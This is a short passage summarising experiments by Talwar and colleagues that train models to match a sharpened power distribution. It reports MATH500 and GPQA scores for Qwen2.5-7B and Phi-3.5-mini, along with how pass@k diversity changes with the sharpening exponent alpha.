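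Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution more closely. Qwen2.5-7B then produced overly short outputs, much as exact search in translation returns empty ones. The less accurate samplers avoid this by missing the highest-scoring texts, as small beams do. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem, perhaps because it had already learned how long an answer should be. It scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, higher than with any other method they tried on that model. The trained version of Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the parallel sampler's 46.6%.

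They also measured how diversity changes with $\alpha$ in the tuned Qwen model. At $\alpha = 4$, pass@k was lower than at smaller values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$ and large $k$, it was higher than with ordinary sampling, so mild sharpening produced correct solutions that the model rarely generated otherwise.
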